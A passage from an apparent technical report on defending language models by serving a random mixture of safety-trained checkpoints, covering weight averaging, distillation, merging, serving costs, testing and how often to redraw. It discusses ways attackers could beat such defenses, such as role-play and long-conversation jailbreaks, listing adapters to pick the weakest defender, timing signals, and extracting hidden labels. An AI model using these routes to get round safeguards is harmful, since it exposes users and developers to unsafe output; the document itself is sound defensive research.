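The mixture can put all its weight on one defender even if that defender isn't the best against every attacker. If defender 3 lost 18% of the time against attacker 1, defender 2 would do better against that attacker, losing 10% of the time. But defender 3's worst case would still be attacker 3, which beats it 20% of the time and beats defender 2 40% of the time, so giving defender 2 any weight would make the worst case worse. The mixture would still be defender 3 alone, but that result would be less certain, because a new attack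 that resembled attacker 1's and succeeded more often could bring defender 2 back into the mixture.

If defender 3 had a 22% loss rate against attacker 1, it would get about 94% of the probability and defender 2 would get the remaining 6%. The worst-case loss rate would fall from 22% to 21.25%, a gain about as small and as hard to verify as the one from adding A to C in the earlier example.

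## Can averaging or distillation turn the mixture into one model?

In principle, a single network can behave exactly like the served mixture. Distillation approximates that network by training one model to imitate the mixture's answers, but the copy always has errors. In the closest known comparison, from poker, a program that drew a stored network for each game beat one that played from a distilled copy. Averaging the defenders' weights takes far less compute, but it produces a new network that doesn't reproduce the mixture and may be safer or less safe than the original defenders. Averaging also tends to work only if the defenders started from the same model and stayed fairly close to each other.

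### Three operations called averaging

People use "averaging" for three ways of combining defenders. The served mixture draws one defender at random and, in the simplest case, uses it for the whole conversation. A developer could instead run all the defenders at once and average their next-token probabilities. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one.) Or the developer could average the defenders' weights and run the single resulting network.

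Suppose a dangerous recipe has two steps, each useless without the other, and an attacker asks for both. Defender D always gives step 1 and withholds step 2, and defender E does the reverse. For simplicity, each step is one token and each network has a single weight, *x*, which is 1 for D and −1 for E. A network gives step 1 if *x* is above −0.5 and step 2 if *x* is below 0.5. The table shows what the attacker gets when the developer combines D and E in equal parts.

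| | Step 1 only | Step 2 only | Both steps | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per conversation | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged probabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Averaged weights | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With averaged probabilities, each step independently has a 50% chance of appearing, so the attacker gets both steps a quarter of the time. With averaged weights, *x* is 0, which meets both conditions, so the attacker always gets the full recipe.

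The averaged network could equally have been safe. If networks gave step 1 only when *x* was above 0.5 and step 2 only when *x* was below −0.5, D and E would behave as before, but the averaged network, with *x* = 0, would give neither step. The developer can't predict the averaged network's behaviour from that of D and E alone, so has to test it.

### The single policy that matches a random draw

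Write σ(*d*) for the probability of drawing defender *d*, *h* for the conversation so far, and π<sub>*d*</sub>(*y* | *h*) for the probability that *d* gives to the next token *y*. Let *L*<sub>*d*</sub>(*h*) be the product of the probabilities that *d* would have given to each token the service has already written in this conversation. The policy that behaves exactly like one draw per conversation is

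π(*y* | *h*) = Σ *s*<sub>*d*</sub>(*h*) × π<sub>*d*</sub>(*y* | *h*), where *s*<sub>*d*</sub>(*h*) = σ(*d*) *L*<sub>*d*</sub>(*h*) / Σ σ(*e*) *L*<sub>*e*</sub>(*h*).

Both sums run over the defenders. By Bayes' rule, the share *s*<sub>*d*</sub>(*h*) is the probability that defender *d* is answering, given the defender's text so far. The attacker's messages don't appear in *L* because the attacker writes them without knowing which defender was drawn.

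In a less extreme version of the recipe example, D gives step 1 with probability 90% and step 2 with probability 10%, and E does the reverse. With one draw per conversation, the attacker gets both steps 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, whichever defender is drawn. The formula gives the same answer. Step 1 appears half the time, and D's share then rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. Step 2 follows with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so both steps appear half of 18%, or 9%, of the time. Averaging the probabilities without updating the shares would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

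In game theory, the general result is called Kuhn's theorem. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) proves a version for poker programs and adds that an opponent cannot tell from the play alone whether the program drew one strategy for the whole game or computed the combined strategy at each step. So a single model that exactly copied a defender mixture would have the same attack success rate as the mixture against any attacker who sees only the text.

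The shares can change quickly. If D gives each token a probability that is on average 5% higher than E's, the odds in favour of D exceed 100 to 1 after 100 tokens. A network that copies the mixture therefore has to sample its first words at random and then stay consistent with whichever defender those words resembled.

A distilled copy also has to sample its tokens to reproduce the mixture. Many services make a model favour its most likely tokens, and at the extreme it always picks the top one. Take the earlier mixture of 5/12 A and 7/12 B, and suppose that the two defenders always open their replies with different words. A perfect copy that always picked the most likely token would open like B every time and then carry on as B. The attacker could then rely on role-play, which succeeds 35% of the time against B, compared with 22.5% against the mixture. The served mixture avoids this problem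 because the random choice between A and B happens outside the networks.

### When averaging weights works

Averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a useless network. For example, a network that multiplies two weights, *u* × *v*, outputs 9 when both are 3 and also when both are −3, but averaging these two versions sets both weights to 0, so the output is 0. Large networks have many such equivalent arrangements of weights, since swapping two internal units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Networks trained separately from random starting weights usually end up in different arrangements, but networks that start from the same trained model stay in the same arrangement, at least for a while.

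Even then, the gap between averaging weights and averaging probabilities depends on how far apart the networks are. If an answer's probability changes smoothly as the weights move from one network to the other, its value at the midpoint differs from the average of the two networks' probabilities by roughly *c* × *D*²/8, where *D* is the distance between the networks and *c* measures how sharply the probability curves. Halving the distance cuts the gap to about a quarter. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are close together, so averaging their weights is close to averaging their next-token probabilities. This still isn't the same as drawing one checkpoint per conversation, though the difference shrinks as the checkpoints become more alike.

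A model soup is a network made by averaging the weights of several networks. The original soups, from 2022, were averages of copies of one pretrained image model, each fine-tuned with different training settings, and they classified images more accurately. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) averaged networks that resist different attacks, which is closer to averaging defenders.

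Their attacks alter images under three limits. One caps the change to any single pixel, another caps the sum of all the changes, and the third, which lies between these two, caps the overall size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a classifier against one kind of attack, then fine-tuned a copy against each of the other two for ten passes through the data. They averaged the three networks in proportions that varied in steps of 0.2 and measured every combination.

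The best soup, which left out the network specialized in the middle attack, resisted all three attacks on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three at once. For some pairs of similar attacks, an intermediate soup was more robust than either ingredient and joint training did no better than the soups, but joint training was better for the two most different attacks. The shared starting network also had to be robust already, because brief fine-tuning worked badly from an ordinary classifier.

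A soup can combine its ingredients' strengths in a single answer, which a random draw cannot do. But the defenders in a good mixture fail on different prompts, and the results of Croce and colleagues suggest that averaging gets harder as the ingredients' training differs more. The equilibrium probabilities are also the wrong proportions for a soup. Drawing A with probability 5/12 balances two success rates, which doesn't imply that A should supply 5/12 of each weight. A developer should try many proportions on validation attacks, as Croce and colleagues did.

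The defenders that Ma and colleagues trained in the Gamified Red-teaming Solver are harder to average because LoRA stores each defender's changes as two thin matrices that must be multiplied together. Averaging each matrix separately across defenders can cancel changes on which the defenders agree, as with *u* and *v* above. Multiplying out each defender's matrices first and averaging the results avoids this. No one appears to have tested either method on such a population.

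### Moving averages in language-model games

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) used averaged weights in place of a population when training a language model to write summaries. In its game, two players each submit a summary, and the better one, according to a model of human preferences, wins. Fictitious play would pit the learner against a mixture of all its past versions, but storing them and generating text with them takes a lot of memory and computation. One of the paper's algorithms, Nash-EMA, instead uses a single opponent whose weights are a moving average of the learner's. Munos and colleagues describe this opponent as a first-order approximation to the mixture of past policies, so it is accurate while those policies stay close together.

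They also tested the averaged network as a final model, using a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare its summaries with those from other models. The decay rate of the moving average was 0.999 in one run and 0.9995 in the other, so the averages reach back roughly 1,000 and 2,000 updates.

| How often the judge preferred | Decay 0.999 | Decay 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights over the latest weights | 48.0% | 65.9% |
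| Latest weights over a standard baseline | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Averaged weights over the same baseline | 47.7% | 51.0% |

The baseline is a model trained in the usual way on a single reward score. Averaging helped a lot in the run whose latest weights were poor and made little difference in the other. Munos and colleagues' preferred algorithm, which plays against a blend of the current model and the starting one and needs no averaging at the end, beat the better of the two averaged models 55.3% of the time. The judge assessed the quality of summaries, and no opponent searched for weaknesses, so the comparison provides little evidence about exploitability. It also omits a stored mixture of past versions, which the moving average approximates.

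AdvGame, the attacker-defender system whose final defender is a moving average, uses this technique for a slightly different purpose. In the theory that Paulus and colleagues build on, the learner generates its practice data from a geometric mixture of the current and starting models. This mixture multiplies the two models' probabilities, each raised to a power, instead of adding them. Sampling answers from it takes too much compute for large models, so AdvGame uses the moving average in its place.

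The average begins as a copy of the starting model, but with a decay rate of 0.95, that copy's share falls to 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, after 100 steps. The rest is the blend of neighbouring checkpoints described earlier, so AdvGame's low attack success rates are not evidence that averaging would work on defenders trained against different attackers.

### Does merging keep safety training?

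Developers often merge language models that are good at different tasks, and the evidence on whether safety training survives is mixed. *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) argues that common merging methods can keep a model's general performance while weakening its safety. It cites 2024 work by Hammoud and co-authors, in which including one badly behaved model could make the merged model unsafe even though its ordinary test scores barely changed.

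Roy and colleagues also suggest a mechanism, in which safety training may make a small, structured change to the weights that steers unsafe prompts towards refusal and leaves ordinary prompts almost alone. If only one of four input models has that change, a plain average keeps a quarter of it. Their method starts from a safety-trained model, penalizes movement in the directions that safety depends on most, and adds another penalty if a safety score drops below a set floor. On five model families, it scored better on safety than four other merging methods and was at least as helpful as the best input model.

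*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested dilution directly by averaging each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its base model, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base model's share rose, and levelled off near the base models' scores of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about flat. Averaging a population of defender checkpoints could dilute safety in the same way, since the earliest ones may have had little safety training.

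*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also argues that merging a base model with its instruction-tuned version gives a model that is inherently at least as safe as the base model. The scores fit that claim, but it doesn't hold in general. In the recipe example, the average of D and E reveals both steps, which neither D nor E ever does.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that models made by merging pairs of task-specific models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, but inherited weaknesses from their shared pretrained model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model's safety may vary with its capability, so a single overall safety score can hide problems.

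Most of this work merges one safety-trained model with others that have learned different skills. Averaging several defenders should dilute the safety training less, because all of them have had it. But averaging may damage a defender's resistance to disguised attacks more easily than its habit of refusing plain requests, and tests on plain requests wouldn't detect that loss.

### How distillation copies a mixture

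To distil a mixture, the developer draws a defender for each practice conversation, uses it for every reply, and trains a new network to predict its tokens. The developer doesn't need to label which defender wrote them. Defenders that are likely to write a particular opening supply most of the examples that continue from it, so the data already contain each defender in the right proportion, and a network that fit the data perfectly would follow the formula above.

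Training a network on the defenders' average next-token probabilities over existing conversations does not reproduce the mixture if the average uses fixed weights. In the recipe example, the network would give the attacker both steps 25% of the time, because the weights would not change to reflect what the first step revealed about the defender.

Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, builds distillation into training. Each player trains one network by reinforcement learning to beat the opponent, and another by imitation to reproduce the average of the player's past behaviour. According to Steinberger, the method learned a competitive strategy for limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, in 14 days on a single graphics processor.

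Deep CFR, introduced in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer et al., 2018), later outperformed it. In each situation, the algorithm tracks how much more the player would have won by always choosing a given action. It then plays actions in proportion to that regret, ignoring any that have done worse than average. Its successive strategies can circle the equilibrium, but their average converges to it.

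Deep CFR trains a new value network in each iteration to estimate the regrets. At the end, it trains a policy network to imitate the average strategy, using samples collected during the iterations and giving later iterations more weight. This distills a mixture with one member per iteration. Brown and colleagues mention that one could instead keep every value network and play with one drawn at random.

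### Drawing a stored network against playing from a copy

Steinberger tested that alternative, which he calls Single Deep CFR. Before each game, the program draws a stored value network, with probability proportional to its iteration number, and uses it for the whole game. If the value networks are accurate, this reproduces the average strategy exactly. Deep CFR's policy network might not match the average strategy even with perfect learning, because it learns from a limited sample of situations.

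The two programs used the same value networks in every experiment, so they differed only in how they turned those networks into a strategy. That makes the comparison unusually clean. Steinberger ran it on two games:

- **Leduc poker** is a tiny game with six cards and two betting rounds, small enough to compute the worst-case opponent exactly. Averaged over five runs, the program that drew networks was less exploitable than the one with the distilled network, even though Steinberger chose the settings to favour the latter.
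- **Five-flop hold'em** is much larger, so the two programs played each other, with 3 million hands for each measurement. The program that drew networks won clearly. Its margin was sizeable early on, and it kept winning after the stored samples had reached their limit of 40 million per player. The 95% intervals were between 5.4 and 6.5 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand either way. For comparison, ten thousandths is a good margin between human players in a similar game.

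Steinberger also measured where the distilled network went wrong in the larger game. He compared the two strategies on 200,000 hands per player, against an opponent that played at random. They put about 0.6% of their probability on different actions at the first decision, 2.6% after two player actions, and 8.8% after five. Situations deep in the game come up less often, so the distilled network had fewer examples to learn from there.

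The gap between the programs depends on the game, and it was smaller in a version of Leduc with more card ranks and more betting. Steinberger suspects that small errors in the probabilities matter less there because a player's bets reveal less about the hidden card. In ordinary Leduc, keeping only a random subset of the value networks made exploitability stop improving and begin to oscillate. Brown and colleagues had been more optimistic about this approach.

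Storing every network is easy in poker, where each takes less than 400 kilobytes. *DREAM* (2020), a later paper on learning such games, calls the extra disk space a minor drawback. Language models are many thousands of times larger. However, distillation should be easier for them in two ways than it was for the poker networks. A defender mixture may have only three or four members, where Deep CFR had hundreds, and a distilled defender can start from one of those members instead of from random weights. Distillation is harder in another way, because a defender chooses each token from tens of thousands, while a poker player in these games chooses among three actions.

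### One network with a member label

One network can also contain several defenders without blending them. Neural population learning (NeuPL), a relative of PSRO that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, trains one network to play every member of the population. An extra input, which describes the mixture of opponents a member trained against, determines which member the network plays.

A chat service could give the network a hidden label at the start of each conversation, drawn at random with the equilibrium probabilities, and the network would answer as the defender with that label. The network would not have to infer from its own earlier words which defender it was imitating, so it should be easier to train than an unlabelled copy. The choice of defender would also stay random even if the service always picked the most likely token. AlphaStar's final networks did something loosely similar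 by following strategies sampled from human games.

The label has to stay secret, but attackers can often get a model to reveal hidden instructions. The service could reduce this risk by supplying the label as an internal signal instead of text. A harder problem is that the members share almost all their weights, so they may have the same weak spots. If a prompt works under every label, drawing the label at random gives no protection against it. The developer should therefore test whether attacks that beat the network under one label also beat it under the others.

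### Attackers can look for copying errors

Small differences between the copy and the mixture at each token can add up to a large difference over a whole reply. If the copy puts at most a fraction ε of its probability on different tokens at each step, then over *T* tokens any attacker's success rates against the two can differ by at most *T* × ε. For a 300-token reply, the limit is 3 percentage points if ε is 0.01% and 30 points if ε is 0.1%. These are upper limits, and errors that only change the wording usually do no harm.

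But distillation makes the error small only on average over the practice conversations, and an attacker can search for prompts where the copy fails. Suppose the copy matches the mixture on 999 prompts in 1,000 and complies with the harmful request on the last one. A test on similar prompts would show an error of 0.1%, but an attacker who found the failing prompt could use it every time. In Steinberger's measurements, the errors were largest in the least common situations, and attackers on chat models steer conversations into uncommon situations. His opponent for that measurement played at random, so an opponent looking for mistakes might have found larger ones.

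The developer can reduce this risk by training an attacker against the copy, collecting the conversations in which the copy fails, and distilling again on the original defenders' answers to the same prompts. Each round takes more computing, and a new attacker may still find other errors.

A distilled model doesn't have to copy the mixture's failures, either. The developer can generate answers from all the defenders and train only on those that a judge rates as safe and helpful. A network that learned the better defender's answer to every prompt would combine A's strengths with B's and beat their mixture. CoER improved most from a similar step, in which Zhang and colleagues trained its defender on safe runs by stronger models. But the distilled model would also learn from any unsafe or unhelpful answers that the judge wrongly approved.

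Averaging the weights or distilling the mixture produces a new defender, which the old payoff table has no measurements for. With 15 attackers in the population, adding it takes only 15 more match-ups, and the developer can then solve the table again. If the solution still gives a large share to the original members, they resist some attack better than the single model does. If the new model gets all the probability, its worst case over the attacks measured so far is at least as good as the mixture's, although it may do worse on particular attacks. The new model should then face a newly trained attacker, like any other candidate.

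## What does it cost to serve and maintain several checkpoints?

Serving a mixture takes no more computation per answer than serving one model, because a single defender writes each answer and the defenders are all the same size. The extra costs come from holding more weights in memory, idle hardware, less reuse of prompt caches, and maintenance. A busy service can avoid most of the hardware costs, and so can a small one if its defenders are LoRA adapters on a shared base model. Both kinds of service need more maintenance as the number of defenders grows. Nobody appears to have measured these costs for a mixture of defenders, so the best available figures come from services that host many different models.

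### Memory for five defenders

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so five full copies take 700 GB. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on serving many models from shared GPUs, gives the same 140 GB figure.

LoRA adapters are much smaller. An adapter of rank *r* for a matrix with *h* rows and *d* columns contains *r* × (*h* + *d*) numbers, where the full matrix contains *h* × *d*. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, tested rank-64 adapters on a 70-billion-weight model whose matrices have 8,192 rows and columns, and say that adapters typically change four matrices per layer. With 80 layers, the number that *Multi-LoRA Serving and Adapter Management* gives for Llama-3.1-70B, one adapter takes

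4 × 80 × 64 × (8,192 + 8,192) × 2 bytes ≈ 0.67 GB.

Five adapters and one base model take about 143.4 GB. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the general rule that total storage is one base model plus *N* adapters, instead of *N* full models.

The weights take up memory that could otherwise hold conversations in progress. Each conversation needs a KV cache, which stores the network's intermediate results for every token so far. *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) calculates how many conversations fit at once by subtracting the size of the weights from the usable memory and dividing the rest by the memory per conversation. In its example, the same GPU memory holds 16 conversations of up to 64,000 tokens, or 128 of up to 8,000. The next table applies this rule to a server with four 80 GB GPUs, assuming 90% of the memory is usable.

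| Defenders on the server | Weights | Room for conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 140 GB | 148 GB |
| One base model and five adapters | 143.4 GB | 144.6 GB |
| Two full copies | 280 GB | 8 GB |
| Five full copies | 700 GB | Do not fit |

Five adapters cost the server about 2% of its room for conversations, and a second full copy costs it about 95%.

A developer can serve several defenders from one shared base model only if they were trained as adapters from the start, as Ma and colleagues' were. If training changed all the weights, each defender needs its own full copy. Sharing a base model may make the mixture less safe, though, because the adapters probably have more weak spots in common than separately trained networks do.

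### Busy services and small ones

Loading a full copy of each defender's weights takes no extra memory if the service needs many replicas (running copies of a model) anyway. Suppose traffic fills 20 replicas, each with 140 GB of weights, and the mixture gives its five defenders probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The developer can load them onto 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 replicas. The weights take up 20 × 140 = 2,800 GB, as they would with one model. But a service with only enough traffic for one replica has to run five, one for each defender.

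| Replicas needed for one model | Replicas needed for the mixture | Extra memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 560 GB |
| 4 | 6 | 280 GB |
| 10 | 11 | 140 GB |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The second column rounds each defender's share of the traffic up to a whole replica, so small probabilities waste the most capacity. If a defender in the 20-replica service had a probability of 1%, its replica would run at a fifth of the normal load, and the other 19 would run about 4% above the normal load.

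The developer can round the number of replicas for each defender but should keep the mixture probabilities exact. The earlier mixture of 5/12 A and 7/12 B lost 22.5% of the time at worst. On 20 replicas, the nearest split is 8 for A and 12 for B. A router that picks a replica at random would then serve A 40% of the time, and the worst case would rise to 23%. If the router instead draws a defender with the exact probabilities and then picks one of that defender's replicas, the worst case stays at 22.5%, and A's replicas are about 4% busier than average. The router also shouldn't send overflow to whichever defender is free, because the real probabilities would then change with traffic and the guarantee would no longer apply.

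Small pools of replicas also run out of room more often when traffic fluctuates. Suppose each replica can hold 16 conversations and the average load is 12 per replica. If conversations arrive independently, 20 replicas serving one model almost never run out of room, because short-term rises and falls largely cancel out. A defender with a single replica would have more than 16 conversations about 10% of the time. Its users would have to wait, or the developer would have to buy a second replica for a defender that handles only 5% of the traffic.

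### Sharing GPUs between full copies

A small service might try to fit several full copies onto fewer GPUs, but this makes batching harder. A GPU handles many conversations at once by multiplying all their data by the same weights, so requests for different models can't share a batch (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Aegaeon*).

Xiang and colleagues studied Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, where 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests and took up 17.7% of the GPUs. Their system, Aegaeon, moves models in and out of GPU memory between tokens instead of waiting for a request to finish. In a production trial with 47 models, it cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213 and raised average utilisation from 13–34% to 48%.

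That saving came from models that sat idle most of the time, receiving an average of 0.037 requests per second each. The defenders in a mixture are busier. Xiang and colleagues show that a model receiving λ requests per second, each taking *T* seconds, has at least one request in progress a fraction 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup> of the time. With their average of 16.8 seconds per request and the five probabilities above, a service that receives one request every ten seconds has about 1.4 defenders active on average, compared with 0.8 for a single model. At one request per second, about 4.3 of the five are active. Pooling can therefore help a mixture with very little traffic, but the benefit disappears well before the service is large.

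Swapping models in and out of memory also works poorly for a mixture, because drawing models at random produces alternating requests. Yu and colleagues found that when requests for two models alternate, a server that swaps them can spend more time reloading weights than answering. Giving each model a fixed share of memory avoids the swapping but wastes the memory of idle models. In one production trace, half the GPU memory was occupied but unused.

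Prism keeps the weights of busy models loaded and shares one pool of conversation memory among all the models. Yu and colleagues report that, at the same response times, it achieves up to twice the cost savings of the best earlier systems or serves up to 3.5 times as many requests. Companies run its memory-sharing component on more than 10,000 GPUs. The reported gains are the best results on traffic that shifts between dozens of models, so a mixture whose checkpoints each receive a steady share of requests would probably gain less.

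Tight response-time limits also favour keeping every defender loaded. Aegaeon lost its advantage over a system with fixed placement when Xiang and colleagues required the first token within 2 seconds and later tokens every 20 milliseconds. *Scepsy* (2026) beat Aegaeon on two workloads that combine several models, partly because it kept all of them loaded.

### Batching adapters on a shared base

Adapters avoid the batching problem. If *x* is the data going into a layer, *W* the base weights, and *A* and *B* the two thin matrices of an adapter, the layer's output is

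*x*(*W* + *AB*) = *xW* + *xAB*.

The server can compute *xW* for all conversations together, whichever defender each one uses, and then add the *xAB* for each conversation's defender. When *W* has 8,192 rows and columns and *AB* has rank 64, computing *xAB* takes about 1.6% as many multiplications as computing *xW*.

*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems for serving several adapted models, with 2 milliseconds of added latency per token. Sheng and colleagues (2023) compared applying adapters on the fly to a shared base model with serving full copies that each had an adapter merged in. On one 80 GB GPU, five on-the-fly adapters on a 7-billion-weight model handled 8.05 requests per second, and five merged copies handled 2.04. With two adapters on a 13-billion-weight model, the figures were 4.49 and 3.83, so a mixture of two may gain little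 from on-the-fly adapters if both merged copies fit on the GPU.

Adapter overhead now depends mostly on how many adapters the server handles at once. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a September 2026 version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. In a batch of 256 requests, going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-weight model, and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on a 7-billion-weight one. The main cause is that vLLM sets aside GPU work for each adapter as if that adapter served the whole batch.

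LoRazor removes much of this waste. With 128 adapters it was 2.57 and 3.02 times as fast as vLLM on the two models, but with four it was only 1.04 and 1.12 times as fast. A mixture of three or four defenders therefore seems to add little overhead that software could remove. The comparison doesn't include a single model with its adapter merged in, so it doesn't show the full overhead of using adapters.

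LoRazor gets part of its speed by switching the adapter off partway through many answers and letting the base model finish. A defender mixture shouldn't use this shortcut, because the defender's safety training is in the adapter and an attacker might get a harmful ending from the base model after a safe beginning. Li and colleagues found that the shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points on mathematics, database queries, and science and medical questions, but they did not test safety. Without the shortcut, LoRazor keeps every adapter on throughout, and with 128 adapters it was still 2.33 and 2.44 times as fast as vLLM.

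Standard serving software is also designed for users who know which adapter they are using. According to vLLM's documentation, *LoRA Adapters*, each request names its adapter, and anyone with access to the server can list the ones available. An attacker with that access could pick the weakest defender. The developer needs a router in front of the server to choose the adapter at random and hide the names.

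Response times can also reveal which defender was drawn. The *Multi-LoRA deployment* guide for Ray, another serving program, describes a limit on how many adapters each replica keeps ready. Once the limit is reached, a new adapter replaces the least recently used one. If the limit is below the number of defenders, the one drawn least often will often have to load before it can answer, and an attacker could recognize it by its slow first token. Setting the limit high enough for the whole mixture removes this signal and uses very little extra memory.

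### Losing the prompt cache

In a chat, the prompt for each new turn contains the whole conversation so far. A server that still has the KV cache from the previous turn only needs to process the new text. But the cache depends on the weights that produced it, including the adapter's, so a different defender can't safely reuse it.

Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. Accuracy fell substantially when they switched the adapter off while the model read the prompt and on again while it wrote the answer. They did not test one adapter's cache with another adapter, but that would create the same kind of mismatch.

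The cost depends on how often the defender changes. One example is a conversation of ten turns, each adding 500 tokens for the user's message and the reply combined, with the same five probabilities as before.

| How the service draws and caches | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| One defender for the whole conversation, with its cache | 5,000 |
| A new draw each turn, keeping a cache for every defender used | About 14,300 on average |
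| A new draw each turn, with no reuse | 27,500 |

The middle option also needs memory for up to five caches per conversation. Drawing once per conversation avoids the problem. Redrawing adds the most processing in long conversations and agent tasks, because without cache reuse the total processing grows with the square of the number of turns. Each defender also needs its own cached copy of any prompt opening that many users share, such as the developer's instructions, but a busy service reuses each copy so often that the extra processing hardly matters.

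### Testing and fixing every defender

A mixture of five defenders puts five models in production. Any of them may give a user a harmful answer, so each needs its own tests of safety, over-refusal and general ability.

Measuring only the mixture's average attack success rate takes no more attempts than testing one model. With ten families of attacks and about 1,100 attempts per family, as in the earlier example, 11,000 attempts split among the defenders according to their probabilities measure the average about as precisely as 11,000 attempts on a single model. But the defender used 5% of the time would get only 55 attempts per family, so a measured rate of 20% could be off by about 11 points either way. Giving each defender its own 11,000 attempts takes 55,000 in total. Another 11,000 go to newly trained attackers that face the mixture itself, because their success rate can't be calculated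 from tests on the separate defenders. The total is 66,000 attempts, six times as many as for one model.

A developer who trains a defender to resist a new attack has to check that it still resists the old ones. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that further training can weaken a model's safety even when the new data are harmless. If the new attack works on all five defenders, the developer has to retrain and retest all of them. The developer could instead change the shared base model once, but the adapters were trained on the old base, so all five defenders would still need retesting.

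The mixture's probabilities also depend on the payoff table, so each retrained defender has to be tested against every saved attacker. With 15 saved attackers and 1,100 conversations per match-up, replacing one defender takes 16,500 conversations and replacing all five takes 82,500. Solving the table again then gives a new mixture, and training an attacker to test that mixture takes about 20,000 more conversations at the scale Ma and colleagues used.

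One advantage of a mixture is that when an attack works mainly on one defender, the developer can lower that defender's probability immediately and retrain it later. In the earlier example, where long conversations beat the mixture of A and B 42.5% of the time, solving the table again lowered the worst-case attack success rate to 32.5% without any training. If the mixture runs on 12 replicas, this change would cut A's replicas from five to one. *SageServe* (2025) notes that loading a large model can block GPUs for several seconds to minutes, so the change briefly reduces capacity. If the defenders are adapters on a shared base model, only the router's probabilities need to change.

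Incidents are harder to investigate too. Suppose a user reports a harmful answer from a defender that serves 5% of requests and gives such an answer to that prompt one time in ten. A developer who sends the prompt to the mixture will see the failure once in 200 tries on average, and needs about 140 tries for an even chance of seeing it. If a log shows which defender answered, the developer can query that defender directly and needs only seven tries for the same chance. The log should record the version of the defender and of the mixture for every answer. Users must not be able to see it, because an attacker could use it to predict which defender will answer.

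Routine monitoring has the same weakness. If the complaint rate for the defender that serves 5% of traffic triples from 1% to 3%, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. A developer who doesn't break complaints down by defender could easily miss the increase.

### Limiting the number of defenders

A defender with a probability of 5% needs as much testing as one with 40%, so dropping the rarest members is the obvious way to save money. Suppose the developer drops a defender with probability *w* and scales up the others. An attack's success rate then becomes

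(old rate − *w* × rate against the dropped defender) / (1 − *w*),

which can't exceed the old rate divided by 1 − *w*. For a 5% defender, that means a rate of 20% can rise to at most 21.1%. The limit holds even for attacks nobody has discovered, provided that the attacker doesn't know the draw. Solving the table again for the remaining defenders can only improve on scaling them up, at least for the attacks in the table.

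The best mixture of A, B and C drew A about 5% of the time and C otherwise. Dropping A raises the worst-case attack success rate from 19.2% to 20%, just under the limit of 20.3%, and raises over-refusal from 8.6% to 9%. The developer then no longer has to serve a second model, run a router or test a mixture. Very few developers would do that much work to lower attack success by 0.8 points.

The saving is not always so cheap. Dropping A from the mixture of A and B raises the worst case from 22.5% to 35%.

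A developer can decide how many points of attack success an extra defender must save to be worth serving. If that threshold is two points, adding A to C in the example isn't worthwhile. If the developer also counts over-refusal, serving A and B instead of C alone saves 3.9 points, so the second defender is worth serving.

With a larger population, the developer can solve the table separately for every small set of defenders. Fifteen saved defenders give 575 sets of one, two or three, and each solution takes a fraction of a second. The developer then compares the best single defender, the best pair and the best set of three. Each of these should be measured again on fresh prompts, like any checkpoint chosen for its score. The price of an extra checkpoint should also reflect the hardware it needs. An extra adapter adds little beyond testing and upkeep, but an extra full copy also doubles the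 memory for weights in a service with one replica.

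## How often should the defender be redrawn, and how inconsistent will users find it?

Frequent redraws give attackers more chances to meet a weak defender and users more chances to see answers change. If the service keeps the same defender for longer, an attacker can identify it and choose a suitable attack. No choice of how often to redraw avoids both problems. In the earlier example with defenders A and B, the mixture is safer than B alone only if the attacker gets at most two tries at each request and A and B fail on mostly the same requests. Ordinary users may notice the mixture less, because a single model's refusals already vary from call to call and few harmless requests get a refusal from one defender and an answer from another.

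### Token, turn, conversation or user

| Unit of the draw | How an attacker gets another draw | What the attacker can know about the next defender | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token is a new draw | Only the probabilities | One reply can mix several defenders |
| Turn | Send another message | Only the probabilities | Answers can change between messages |
| Conversation | Start a new conversation | Which one it is, after the first reply | Steady answers until the next conversation |
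| User | Open another account | Which one it is, for as long as the draw lasts | Steady answers, but other users may get different ones |

Drawing a new defender for each token is the easiest option to rule out. It amounts to averaging the defenders' next-token probabilities with fixed weights. In the earlier recipe example, this gave the attacker both steps 25% of the time, while drawing one defender per conversation never did. A strong defender may also finish a harmful answer that a weak one started. Wallace and colleagues found that models follow planted text that resembles their own reasoning, and a half-written answer from another defender could have the same effect.

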